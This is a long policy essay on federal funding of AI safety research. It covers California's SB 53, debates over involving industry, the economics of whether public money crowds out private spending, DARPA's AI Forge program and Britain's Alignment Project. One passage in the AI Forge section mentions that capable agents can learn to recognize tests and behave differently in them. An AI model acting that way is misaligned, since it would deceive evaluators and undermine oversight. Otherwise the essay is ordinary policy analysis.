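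A research plan can fund a university team that looks for hidden-phrase attacks, or a public test that any customer can run. The Council cited as a precedent NIST's tests of face-recognition software, which gave outsiders some insight into the accuracy of private algorithms. But public research can't make the developer hand over the internal test results that prove it knew of the problem. Getting those results takes a disclosure law, a contract or an employee willing to come forward.

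Suppose a researcher publishes the flaw on the day of release. The developer may still have had no duty to delay or warn anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. Developers must also report certain incidents, including theft of model weights and a loss of control that injures someone (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). SB 53 probably doesn't cover the theft of patient records, though the clinic might still have a claim under its contract or ordinary negligence law.

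Research funding can't impose duties on private firms that take no federal money, because federal research rules mostly don't apply to them. Lawmakers can, and in September 2026 California did so for one product, companion chatbots open to children. Operators must now assess the risks and document safeguards before release, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Public research could still make such duties more practical by producing the tests they rely on.

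A more serious flaw would expose an enforcement gap. Suppose the model gives usable help with a biological weapon, at a level where the developer's published framework rules out release. The developer releases it anyway and states that it followed the framework. This time the developer has broken a duty, but under SB 53 only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI spent that much about every fifteen minutes in 2025. People harmed by the violation can't sue under the law.

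If the attorney general's office has no one who can interpret the test results, or if it has more urgent cases, nothing happens. Public money can help by training technical experts, and Stanford HAI urged agencies to build their own expertise so that they don't rely too much on vendors for oversight. Whether to bring a case remains a legal and political decision.

Politics also affects whether the duty survives. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a December 2025 order seeking one national AI policy threatens SB 53, and that the law lacks the outside audits included in an earlier bill. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California officials proposed safety standards and continuing oversight of developers in November 2026 to close what they see as a federal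 gap.

### What it means to include industry

Other critics think the plans involve companies too little as partners. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made this criticism of the 2019 version in *Strategies to Improve the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. It acknowledged that officials recognized the private sector's importance but said they offered too few concrete steps to engage companies.

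The institute's main proposal is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new systems for a limited time, often under lighter rules, while regulators learn how the systems work. Britain's financial regulator created a well-known example in 2015. Since some research institutions don't plan to sell anything and would gain little from lighter rules, the institute suggested offering them cloud computing time to take part. It also wanted a way to track what federal AI grants achieve, which would help show whether public money changes anything.

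The case for partnership is reasonable because companies know their systems best. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, argues that businesses on the front lines are best placed to spot new problems. OpenAI's researchers did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. In its comments on the 2025 plan, Business Roundtable also supported the US AI Safety Institute, which CAISI replaced, and asked for joint research on securing AI systems before and after release. However, it wanted standards to be voluntary and "industry-driven".

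The companies disagree about how much outside scrutiny they want. IBM recommended leaving third-party audits, one way of closing the information gap, out of standards, saying they could slow early development, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025). Anthropic asked for federal funding of interpretability research, which would narrow that gap, and said this work shouldn't be confined to companies.

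"Include industry" can describe two different relationships. Business groups mean that companies help choose research subjects, share data and write standards, while West means that the government examines companies, funds research they might not welcome, and enforces the law against them. A useful test is who chooses the research questions and who can block publication of the results. A testing program in which the company picks the tests is a partnership, whatever it is called, while a sandbox in which regulators publish everything they learn is close to oversight.

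The administration leans toward partnership with industry. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, calls for changing or eliminating "excessive regulation". But its list of critical AI fields includes interpretability and control, adversarial robustness and AI security, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). These subjects were absent from the AI priorities in the July budget memo. A more detailed AI strategy is due, so officials can still say who should do this research and who should see the results.

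AI Now has taken a harsher view of the administration than it did of the 2023 plan. Its co-directors, West and Amba Kak, said that "Big Tech interests" wrote the 2025 AI Action Plan, and more than 90 organizations launched a rival plan, according to the AI Now Institute. The overlap between company requests and the Action Plan is weak evidence that those interests wrote it.

### Objections and replies

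A research plan is not a regulation, as the Council itself said, and the Council can't impose liability by publishing a list of research priorities. It would therefore be wrong to claim that the 2023 plan should have closed all three gaps. West doesn't quite claim that, since she told readers to consider the plan alongside other measures, including work at the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies.

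Her narrower point still holds despite the objection, because research priorities affect what evidence exists when a legislator writes a duty or a lawyer tries to prove that a company broke one. The Council also referred readers to NIST's risk management framework, but that framework is voluntary and contains no binding rules. Research is slow, however, and a method that takes four years to develop may arrive long after the model it was meant for.

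On one view, involving companies invites capture, because even a plan written to scrutinize them would give them more chances to shape it. But full separation has a drawback, since outsiders can't study the strongest models without access. In 2021, AI Now and Data & Society proposed a middle course of barring companies from co-funding NSF's AI research institutes while using federal resources to audit corporate systems. Under current policy, agencies are instead instructed to favor projects that have outside funders.

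Public money doesn't guarantee independence. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, argues that federal research can offer neutrality and continuity in evaluating AI. Both depend on how the government behaves. The Atlantic Council reports that the Office of Management and Budget has proposed letting agencies end grants that no longer serve their priorities or the national interest. Under such a rule, a professor whose audit embarrassed a company with friends in the administration might have reason to fear losing a grant.

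The rationale behind NSF's 2025 request for comments is that scarce public money is used efficiently when it funds subjects that industry neglects. This is a good argument, and it can also support West's aims. Independent testing is one such subject, because few companies will pay an outsider to publish their failures.

Because companies study safety, an official could reasonably decide that interpretability is already covered. CNAS offers a better test, recommending funding for work that companies have no commercial incentive to prioritize or publish. A safety method that one developer keeps internal still leaves a gap for everyone else.

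ITIF objects for a different reason, arguing that the 2023 plan was already too focused on preventing harm and that a safer system won't necessarily be useful or widely adopted. That is true, and money spent on audits can't be spent on, say, better medical data. Yet ITIF's own example supports more research on reliability. The Veterans Health Administration was testing a chatbot that gives diabetic patients health information, and ITIF found little research showing which technical features matter most to such a tool's reliability. Such research would help a hospital decide whether to adopt the tool and help a harmed patient show what went wrong.

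Existing law applies to AI companies. West agrees, and her main remedy is to enforce it, so the dispute is about whether anyone does. Penalties can be large. In August 2026, one of the largest social media companies agreed to pay 47 states, Washington, D.C. and US territories up to $17.1 billion and to change its platform to protect young users, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The full amount would be 17,100 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, and a company that expects to pay that much has a strong reason to be careful.

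However, the settlement came after thousands of teenagers, schools and states had accused social media companies of hooking young users, and it concerned harms that many people could see and describe. A flaw that appears once in 200 attempts is much harder to trace. California's lawmakers evidently thought existing law wasn't enough for chatbots, because they added risk assessments and independent audits the following month. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, her Senate testimony mostly about financial risk, West (2026) also urged Congress to use its oversight powers before a crisis, because the public bears the losses when companies take the risks. The clinic in the example could sue only after learning that the developer's model had caused the hole, and public research could help it find that out.

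## When public research money changes what companies spend

Public research that could help the clinic may also crowd out work that companies would have paid for themselves. Economists have studied this risk since the 1950s, mostly in defense, energy and medicine. Their results have become more favorable to public funding, but few of the firms they studied resemble OpenAI or Google.

### Why developers underspend on safety, and why they spend at all

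A profit-seeking company funds research until the next dollar spent would return less than a dollar. Published safety research is a public good, so much of the return goes to rivals and companies have less reason to fund it. Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson described this problem for research in general around 1960, and David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, treat it as the central reason for governments to support research. Companies do seem to respond to this incentive. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, found that firms do more research when they use the results themselves and less when their rivals use them.

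Some of the harm that safety work prevents would fall on others, so the developer has less reason to pay to prevent it. Better precautions in the Gemini test in May would have spared three other companies an intrusion, while Google would have gained mainly by avoiding embarrassment and legal trouble.

Careful testing also takes time. Two more months of it may add little to a developer's salary costs, but many customers may sign up with a faster rival in the meantime. If every developer waited, none would lose customers this way, but no developer can arrange that alone.

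Developers still spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety, judging by the rough estimate for Anthropic's computing. They have commercial reasons to do so. A hospital won't buy an assistant that invents drug doses, an injured customer can sue, and a security breach makes the news. Some safety methods also improve the product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. These motives push developers toward reliability that customers will notice, but give them much less reason to protect strangers whom a model might harm or to run tests that would mostly help competitors. Public money therefore has a better chance of adding to safety work in those areas.

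### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding how much to spend on safety research this year, and the x-th million dollars it spends brings it a benefit of 40/x million dollars. The 10th million is worth $4 million, the 40th $1 million and the 50th $800,000. The company therefore stops at $40 million.

Society as a whole, including the company, gains 100/x million dollars from the x-th million spent, so the best total is $100 million. The $60 million that the company leaves unspent would have produced about $92 million in benefits (100/x added up from 40 to 100), so a choice that makes sense for the company costs society a net $32 million or so.

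Now suppose the government pays a university $30 million to do the same kind of research the company would have done, and the university publishes everything. The company already benefits from that research, so the next million dollars it spends is in effect the 31st. It therefore spends only $10 million, and the total is still $40 million. The public money has saved the company $30 million without adding any research. To reach $100 million this way, the government would have to pay for all of it, because the company would stop spending once public funding reached $40 million.

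Publicly funded research can also make the company's own research more valuable. The $30 million might pay for a shared collection of models with known hidden flaws, which any developer can use to test its detection methods. If that raises the benefit of the company's x-th million to 50/x, the company spends $50 million and the total is $80 million, so each public dollar adds about 33 cents of private spending.

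Finally, the government could pay 60% of the cost of the company's safety research. Each million dollars of research then costs the company $400,000, so it keeps adding research until the 100th million, which brings it exactly $400,000.

| Public action | Company pays ($ million) | Government pays ($ million) | Total research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Research that replaces the company's | 10 | 30 | 40 |
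| Research that makes the company's more valuable | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 60% of each dollar | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Under the 60% subsidy, the company still spends $40 million of its own money, as it would have without the subsidy. An economist who looked only at company-funded spending would find no effect, even though total research spending had risen from $40 million to $100 million.

The government also spends $24 million subsidizing the first $40 million of work, which the company would have done anyway. If it paid 60% of only the work above $40 million, its bill would fall to $36 million and the company would still do $100 million of work. But only the company knows how much it would have done without the subsidy, and it would gain by claiming $20 million instead of $40 million, or by relabeling ordinary product work as safety research.

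The effect of public funding also depends on who chooses the projects. David and colleagues note that tax credits, which leave the choice to firms, tend to favor research that pays off soon. With direct grants, an agency can aim for work whose public benefit far exceeds its private benefit. But David and colleagues also warn that agencies want successes to show, and so may pick projects that companies would have found profitable anyway.

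### How much private money follows public money

It is hard to tell which row of the table is closest to real life, because governments don't hand out research money at random. An agency may fund an industry because the industry is booming, in which case private spending would have risen without the grant, or because the industry is in trouble.

David and colleagues assembled 33 sets of results from about 35 years of studies. In eleven, public money replaced private money on balance. The eleven included 9 of the 19 sets from studies of individual firms or laboratories, but only 2 of the 14 from studies of whole industries or countries.

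Publicly funded research at one firm may help others, an effect that only an industry-wide study would pick up. But the gap between firm-level and industry-wide results could also be misleading. A scientific breakthrough can attract public and private money at the same time, and public money can raise researchers' pay, so that companies spend more without doing more research. The review does not average the results because the programs and industries differed so much.

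The estimates in their review vary widely. Richard Levin and Peter Reiss estimated that companies add between 7 and 74 cents of their own for each public dollar, depending on the specification. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 firms about energy research. They found that an extra federal dollar raised company spending by six cents over two years, while a one-dollar cut lowered it by 25 cents over two years and another 19 cents in the third. The study is small and relies on the executives' own accounts. If the asymmetry is real, though, the cuts to federal AI research that the president requested would lose more private money than an equal increase later would recover.

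The most useful recent figure for federal policy comes from the Congressional Budget Office. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each additional federal dollar for nondefense R&D leads to a total of 25 cents of extra nonfederal research spending over ten years. That figure includes state and local spending as well as companies' money. It is based mainly on work by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who traced what happened after sudden changes in congressional appropriations.

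The 25-cent estimate resembles the third row of the table, with a somewhat weaker response. It is one-twelfth of the three-to-one ratio often quoted for federal prizes. For comparison, the same office found that state and local governments cut their own infrastructure spending by 15 cents for each extra federal dollar. The estimate is an average over all kinds of civilian research, most of it medical, so it is a poor guide to any one field.

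Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found a much larger response. They used defense budgets to isolate cause and effect, because wars and changes of government move these budgets for reasons that have little to do with any one industry's prospects. US military research spending rose under Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after September 11, 2001. Aerospace always receives far more of this money than textiles, so a change in the national budget affects it much more.

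The three economists used these swings to predict public funding, then examined private research spending a year later. Their data covered 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009 and about 12,500 French firms. Across countries, a 10% rise in government-funded research led to about 5% more private research.

In their 2020 revision, they translated that into $6 of extra private research for each public dollar. Because they converted a percentage into dollars, the figure depends on the relative size of private and public research, and private research in the data was nearly twelve times as large. In US aerospace in 2002, where public research was almost as large as private, the same percentage gives $1.9 billion of private research from $3.0 billion of defense research, or 64 cents per dollar. For individual French firms, the estimate was €0.85 of private research per public euro, with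 a margin of error that included zero.

Military research may also raise private spending because a company expects the Pentagon to buy the resulting product. Moretti and colleagues found that military spending outside research didn't predict company research, though they could not completely rule out the effect of expected sales.

### Small firms and published science

The clearest evidence comes from competitions for grants to small companies. In the Department of Energy's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many the department will fund. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are often almost alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

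Howell (2017) made this comparison in *Financing Innovation* and found that an early-stage award about doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported the rise as nine percentage points. The effects were stronger for firms short of cash.

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, followed more than 4,500 applicants for awards. Early awards, worth at most $150,000 in 2013, raised winners' employment by about 19% and their revenue by about 15%. The program required no cost share. Only winners of early awards could apply for larger ones of up to $1 million, which had no measurable effect on employment or revenue. Each previous award a firm had won reduced the next award's effect on its patents by about a fifth.

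Howell reviewed her own research in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The early grants did not crowd out private money on average, but awards seemed to crowd it out at larger firms that won many of them. Almost 40% of early winners never applied for the larger award. Firms with venture capital were overrepresented in this group, so some of the most promising companies had left before the government offered them the larger award.

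The effect of winning also depended on how open the call for proposals was. When the Air Force let firms propose anything it might need, winning raised the chance that the military adopted the technology and that venture capitalists invested. Winning a competition on a narrowly specified topic had no measurable effect on either. Officials writing calls for safety research could take this as a reason to specify the problem and leave the method open.

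Grants to universities work differently, because companies don't receive the money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studies the National Institutes of Health, which funds applications in order of their scores until an institute's budget runs out. Suppose two research areas each have ten applications close to the cutoff, and seven are funded in one area but only three in the other. Normally about half would be funded, or five in each area, so the first area has gained two extra grants, largely by luck, and the second has fallen two short.

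Azoulay and colleagues used such windfalls, and patents' citations of scientific articles, to trace the effect on drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents in that area, after allowing for any private work the money displaced. Half of the patents resulting from the grants concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for.

This is good evidence that companies build on published science, often where nobody planned it, but it doesn't show whether they spent more or less of their own money. Patents are a good measure for drug makers, which depend on them, but they would miss an AI developer's decision to test a model for two more months, because that produces nothing to patent.

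*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) reports less favorable results. It found that people trained at universities foster innovation in companies, but that inventions from universities and public institutes replace corporate inventions and reduce companies' demand for internal research. Companies responded little or not at all to new abstract knowledge by itself. If the same holds for AI safety, a grant that trains interpretability researchers would change what a developer does more than a grant that produces only a theory, while a grant that produces a finished tool might lead the developer to close its own project.

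Howell's NBER summary also covers cuts in federal funding. She and four coauthors followed researchers at 22 universities and found that the cuts led some of them to switch to private funders. Their chance of being named on a patent doubled, but they published less, particularly basic and highly cited work. Private funders were more likely to keep control of the results. So the public can end up with less of the knowledge even when private money fully replaces public money.

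### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The companies that build frontier models are much larger than the firms in the cleanest studies. Only companies with fewer than 500 employees could apply for the grants Howell studied, and the grants helped most when firms were short of cash. David and colleagues explain that a firm that can't raise another dollar spends the whole grant on extra research, while a firm that can borrow, but at a rising cost, adds less than the amount of the grant. If a firm can raise unlimited money at a steady cost, the grant adds research only by making investors see the firm as a safer investment. A few million dollars from the National Science Foundation would hardly change how investors see the risk of OpenAI, which spent $34 billion in 2025.

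The percentages from the defense study give absurd results if applied mechanically. If NIST's $56 million for AI research grew by 10%, and OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development grew by 5% in response, $5.6 million of public money would bring out $950 million of private money. The percentages hold, at best, where public funding is a substantial part of an industry's research. Moretti and colleagues did find signs that large French firms respond more than small ones, but their estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

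A different problem with large subsidies is their cost. If Anthropic spent about $700 million a year on safety computing and the ratios in the invented example applied to it, a 60% subsidy would cost the public about $1 billion a year. That is a quarter of what the federal government reported for all AI research in 2025, and it would go to one company. The government would need a strong reason to believe that the company wouldn't pay for the work itself.

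The size of a public program matters less when it pays for knowledge, because a good method can be worth using whether it cost $2 million or $2 billion to develop. Producing knowledge is the most plausible way for a small federal program to affect a large developer, and evidence from medicine supports this idea more than evidence from grants to firms does. But medical companies had decades to learn how to use public science. The National Institutes of Health also funded 28% of US medical research in 2008, and federal agencies have no comparable role in frontier AI.

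The supply of researchers could also limit what public money achieves. Campbell and colleagues estimate that 54% of federal spending on civilian research goes to labor. If the number of qualified people is fixed in the short term, more money raises their pay or moves them between employers. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that federal research spending raises scientists' pay, and David and colleagues warn that this makes private spending look more responsive to public funding than it is. A company that keeps the same staff through a 10% pay rise spends 10% more on them and gets no extra research.

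Moretti and colleagues found that employment of research workers rose much more than their pay, which suggests that firms could recruit from other industries and countries. Most of their causal estimates were too imprecise to confirm this. Interpretability specialists may be harder to find than engineers in general, though companies probably influence AI researchers' pay far more than federal agencies do.

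Suppose 50 people can do a certain kind of safety research, 40 of them at developers, and a new grant program hires ten of those 40 away. The amount of research stays about the same until universities have trained more people, but the ten can now publish everything they find, so rivals and regulators can use it. That may be worth paying for even with complete crowding out, although the ten may also lose access to the strongest models. Over time, grants that support students can increase the number of researchers, and developers would hire many of them, since most new AI PhDs have been going to industry.

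Public research also takes time to affect companies. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the National Science Foundation spends less than 20% of its basic research money in the year Congress appropriates it and takes about seven years to spend it all. According to David and colleagues, Andrew Toole found that drug companies took six to eight years to respond to public basic research. The lag would probably be shorter in AI, because AI researchers publish and copy methods faster than drug makers can run trials. Even so, grants that Congress funds now can have little effect on the models that developers release next year.

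The most serious difficulty is that these economists measured research spending, patents, revenue and jobs, but nothing like safety practice. A company may do more safety research without changing how it releases models, if managers don't let the results delay a launch. Spending can also fall while practice improves. If a public laboratory produces a test that costs half as much to run, a developer might test more thoroughly and still spend less. By the usual measure, this would count as crowding out.

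A research subsidy also doesn't cover the sales a company loses by delaying a release. In the invented example, suppose that each million dollars of safety work also costs the company $500,000 in sales lost to faster rivals. Each million then effectively costs $1.5 million, so without a subsidy the company stops at about $27 million of safety work instead of $40 million. If the government pays 60% of the research bill, the cost per million falls only to $900,000, and the company stops at about $44 million, compared with $100 million under the same subsidy when delay was free. For work that holds up a release, research money may therefore be much less effective than anything that makes rivals wait too.

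Howell's work suggests a design for a direct test in AI safety. She could compare winners with near misses because the Energy Department let her, as an unpaid employee, use confidential rankings that included the losing applicants. The National Science Foundation or DARPA could give a researcher the same access to its competitions on interpretability and control. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the researcher would have to compare methods instead of companies, to see whether developers later use the methods that narrowly won funding more often than those that narrowly lost.

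That would show whether grants change what developers use, if the developers disclosed their methods. Measuring crowding out would also require data on each company's spending on safety research over several years. One of the few such public figures is Anthropic's estimate, which covers a single week in July.

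## Publicly funded safety research and how it reaches developers

A grant can change a developer's safety practice only through a series of steps. Officials choose a question to fund, researchers find a method, someone tests the method on a large model, a developer adopts it, and the developer then trains, tests or releases a model differently because of it. Outsiders can follow the early steps because agencies announce grants and researchers publish methods. Developers take the later steps in private, and there is little evidence about them.

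### Where the route breaks

An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, might reorder a hospital's supplies and choose the wrong drug at step 300 because it misread a note at step 12. A university team might apply for a grant to develop a method for tracing such failures to their cause. DARPA lists a similar question for AI Forge, its program for university research on reliable and secure AI.

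Publicly funded researchers may choose a question that a developer has already answered privately or doesn't care about. Officials can reduce that risk by asking companies what they need, though companies have little reason to suggest research that would embarrass them.

If the team takes three years to find a method, the agents it studied will be long out of date, and the method may not work on their successors.

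Researchers also need a large model to test a safety method on. NSF acknowledges that university laboratories can no longer afford to create and study powerful models, and that this limits what academics can study. Researchers who can't see inside a company's closed model can work on a smaller open model, but they still have to show that the method works on a stronger one.

A method that works may still be too expensive for the developer. To trace failures, the hospital's supplier would have to keep a detailed record of every run, pay to store it and protect the patient data in it. Some checks also slow a product down, and customers notice a slow product sooner than a rare error.

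A developer that adopts the method may still not change its behavior. After tracing a failure, its engineers could fix the cause and delay the release, or they could release on schedule. Outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened unless the company published what it found and what it did next.

### AI Forge, from plan to first call

AI Forge, a DARPA program, comes closer than any other federal program to covering the whole route from publicly funded research to developers. The White House proposed it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, with NSF and CAISI as partners. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on the main research challenges, according to DARPA's June program guide, *AI Forge*, which doesn't name the eight companies.

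It sets out fifteen challenges, five in each of the areas the Action Plan named: interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Solving several of them would help any developer. For example, DARPA wants tests whose results predict how an agent will perform outside the laboratory, because capable agents can learn to recognize a test and behave differently in it. It also wants a reliable record of how a system was built, including which parts people wrote and which AI wrote.

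Other challenges reflect military needs. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning while in use outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make such systems secure. That leaves little room to ask whether the armed forces should use them at all.

DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, so it should change about twice during a one-year project. The revisions keep the program up to date, but a team may finish its work on a challenge after officials have turned to other challenges.

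The terms for universities appeared in DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated June 1. Each project would run for up to one year and cost $750,000 to $3 million or more, and DARPA expected to make several awards a year. Participants would share results with one another, preferably under an open-source license, and DARPA told universities that couldn't accept this not to respond. DARPA counted nearly 130 responses, although universities had only three weeks to reply and could each submit only one.

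The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the program, according to *About AI Forge* on the program's website, which the software company GovSignals runs. Universities send Riverside a five-page project summary. A Governing Council chooses which teams may present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates the contracts, and after twelve months the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

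The first round had tighter limits than the June request suggested. Projects could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead, and each university could propose only one project, on one challenge. A university with several strong teams therefore had to choose among them before any outside expert saw their ideas. Only US citizens and permanent residents could lead a project, though other researchers could take part with approval.

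Neither DARPA nor GovSignals names the council's members on its program website, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have a vote. Companies do have some part in running the program, since DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), describes a forum of universities, industry and government that will "fund, guide, and manage" the projects. DARPA also told universities that company representatives might see their responses after joining the forum. This could speed adoption, because developers would know early who is working on what. It could also help companies recruit key faculty, who are named in the responses.

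The first round of applications had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the program's website still showed no active projects or published results. DARPA has apparently announced no winners since. If the first contracts began in December 2026, the teams would demonstrate their results around the end of 2027, about 29 months after the Action Plan called for the program. Developers release new models much more often than every 29 months.

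### What $40 million could buy

In October 2026, a Department of War press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer listed AI Forge, with a figure of $40 million, among the subjects on which the department and NSF want to work together under a new agreement. The release doesn't give a period for the money or divide it between the two agencies, so the figure is a weaker commitment than a contract or an appropriation.

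The $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects at the first-round limit, and fewer in practice because some of it would go to administration and to computing, which the limit excludes. For comparison, OpenAI alone pledged $200 million in computing and AI tools to the Genesis Mission that same month, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

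A small program can still matter if enough of its projects get through every step. Suppose, for illustration, that a funded project has to find a method, test it on a large model, get it adopted and change what the developer does, and that each step succeeds half the time. One project in sixteen would pass all four, so one or two of 26 projects would change practice. Doubling the budget would double that number, and so would ensuring that every good method is tested on a large model. An agreement with developers on access might achieve the latter for much less than another $40 million.

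DARPA promises university teams frontier-scale computing and models, through cloud services in the first round, and sets no fixed limit on how much computing a team can request. The kind of access matters most. A team that studies the cause of a failure from outside the model, as one of the interpretability challenges requires, may need only the model's answers and a record of its actions, but a team that wants to explain the internal computations of a closed model needs much more access. DARPA hasn't said publicly whether companies will allow it.

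AI Forge's one-year limit suits a field that changes quickly but makes it harder to train people. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that the latest round of MURI, the Department of War's older program for university teams, gave 20 teams about $7.5 million each over five years. That is $1.5 million a year, the same as the AI Forge limit, though several universities usually share a MURI award. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes one of these projects, in which researchers at five universities will combine machine learning with logical rules to make AI more reliable and release the software openly. A doctoral student could work on it from start to finish. Since companies seem to respond more to trained people than to abstract knowledge, as Arora and colleagues found, AI Forge may be giving up some influence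 on companies in exchange for speed.

### Will companies invest afterwards?

DARPA's case for the program depends on what companies do when the grants end. DARPA argues that the challenges attract little private money because they have no immediate commercial payoff, and that public research can "de-risk" them and "create viable pathways for frontier AI companies to invest". This could work, but only where companies are holding back because of risk.

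Suppose a tool would cost a developer $20 million to build, has a 20% chance of working, and would earn $50 million if it works. The expected earnings are $10 million, so the developer declines. A university project then shows that the idea is sound and raises the chance of success to 60%. Expected earnings rise to $30 million, and the developer invests. But if a working tool would earn only $10 million because few customers want it, the developer would decline even if success were certain.

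DARPA describes the problem as a lack of commercial payoff, which sounds more like the second case. The payoff would then have to come from something else, such as a military contract, a legal duty, or a customer who has learned to ask for the tool. DARPA may well be counting on military contracts, since it tells companies that taking part will expand their "national security credibility". That gives companies a reason to join the program whether or not its research lowers any technical risk.

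Developers already have interpretability and robustness teams, so publicly funded research on these general problems may replace some of their own. Research on narrowly military problems, such as keeping data at different classification levels separate when one agent handles all of it, is less likely to crowd out private research, but also less likely to change how a company tests a consumer chatbot. The best subjects for public funding fall between these two. For example, a method that stops an agent from leaking secrets across military databases might also keep one patient's records out of another's file.

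DARPA states the program's central hypothesis a little differently, predicting that shared research will speed the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies. Faster adoption wouldn't necessarily make practice safer. A better test could give a general justified confidence in a system, but it could also remove the last objection to using one that doesn't deserve that confidence. Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF official responsible for technology partnerships, predicted in NSF's announcement that AI Forge would advance "AI capabilities" and didn't mention safety. The guide emphasizes reliability much more than that quotation does.

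It is also unclear how anyone would find out whether the premise was right. DARPA says it will judge success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership built on shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. It could achieve all of these without any company investing money. The open-source licenses DARPA prefers make adoption easy but hard to trace. They require users to keep a copyright notice when they pass the code on, but a company that runs the code inside its own laboratory doesn't have to tell anyone. The council could instead ask participating companies each year which of the methods they had tried and why they had dropped any of them.

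### Earlier and parallel programs

The nearest American precedent is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which began in 2023 with the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. Its first round awarded about $11 million to university teams. NSF wanted whole systems to be safe, including in conditions their designers hadn't expected. Many of the winners worked on robots, vehicles and other machines that learn by trial and error.

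The rules excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. This is a strict additionality requirement, because companies improve performance anyway. AI Forge has no equally clear public rule. The older program, however, gave developers no formal part in choosing questions or testing methods, and no frontier developer is known to have changed how it releases models because of its grants. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against the program, since developers rarely explain where their methods come from.

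NSF has also paid for research on how people and institutions deal with AI. With NIST, it put $20 million into the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, which four universities run. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) reports that the institute's latest five grants, worth between $40,000 and $160,000 each, include studies of AI training for public health workers and of why people react differently to the same AI failure. Such work can help a hospital or a city decide which AI systems to trust. It isn't aimed at developers, and would have to influence them through better-informed customers.

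The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) can give a team the computers to test a method, though it doesn't choose safety questions. The Wilson Center cites a figure of 600 NAIRR research teams, which shows that the program reaches many people but not how many teams worked on safety or whether a developer used their findings. In July 2026, NSF added $83 million for data systems that researchers can use alongside NAIRR.

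The Allen Institute for AI is building open models with money from NSF and NVIDIA. Researchers will be able to examine how these models work internally without a company's permission. But the models are for scientific work such as finding new materials, and a safety method that works on them may still need adapting for the strongest commercial systems.

Britain has tried something closer to AI Forge, with more money from developers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. The institute says the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Recipients also get computing and advice from the institute's scientists,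 according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers, along with charities and public bodies from Canada and Australia.

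These contributions matter for the American debate over cost share because several rivals put money into the same fund, although in principle no company should want to pay for a safety method that its rivals will get for free. The amounts are small enough to be worthwhile as public relations alone. OpenAI's £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) would cover three and a half hours of its own research and development at its 2025 rate of spending. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, questioned whether safety investment on this scale could keep up with the industry's growth. Even so, a pooled fund may be the easiest way to get developers to pay for neglected research, because no company has to bear the cost alone.

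Pooled funding creates a conflict of interest. Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money wouldn't influence which projects win, and the institute runs the selection. A public list of rejected proposals, or at least of their subjects, would let outsiders check that claim.

| Program | Money | Support for each project | Part played by developers |
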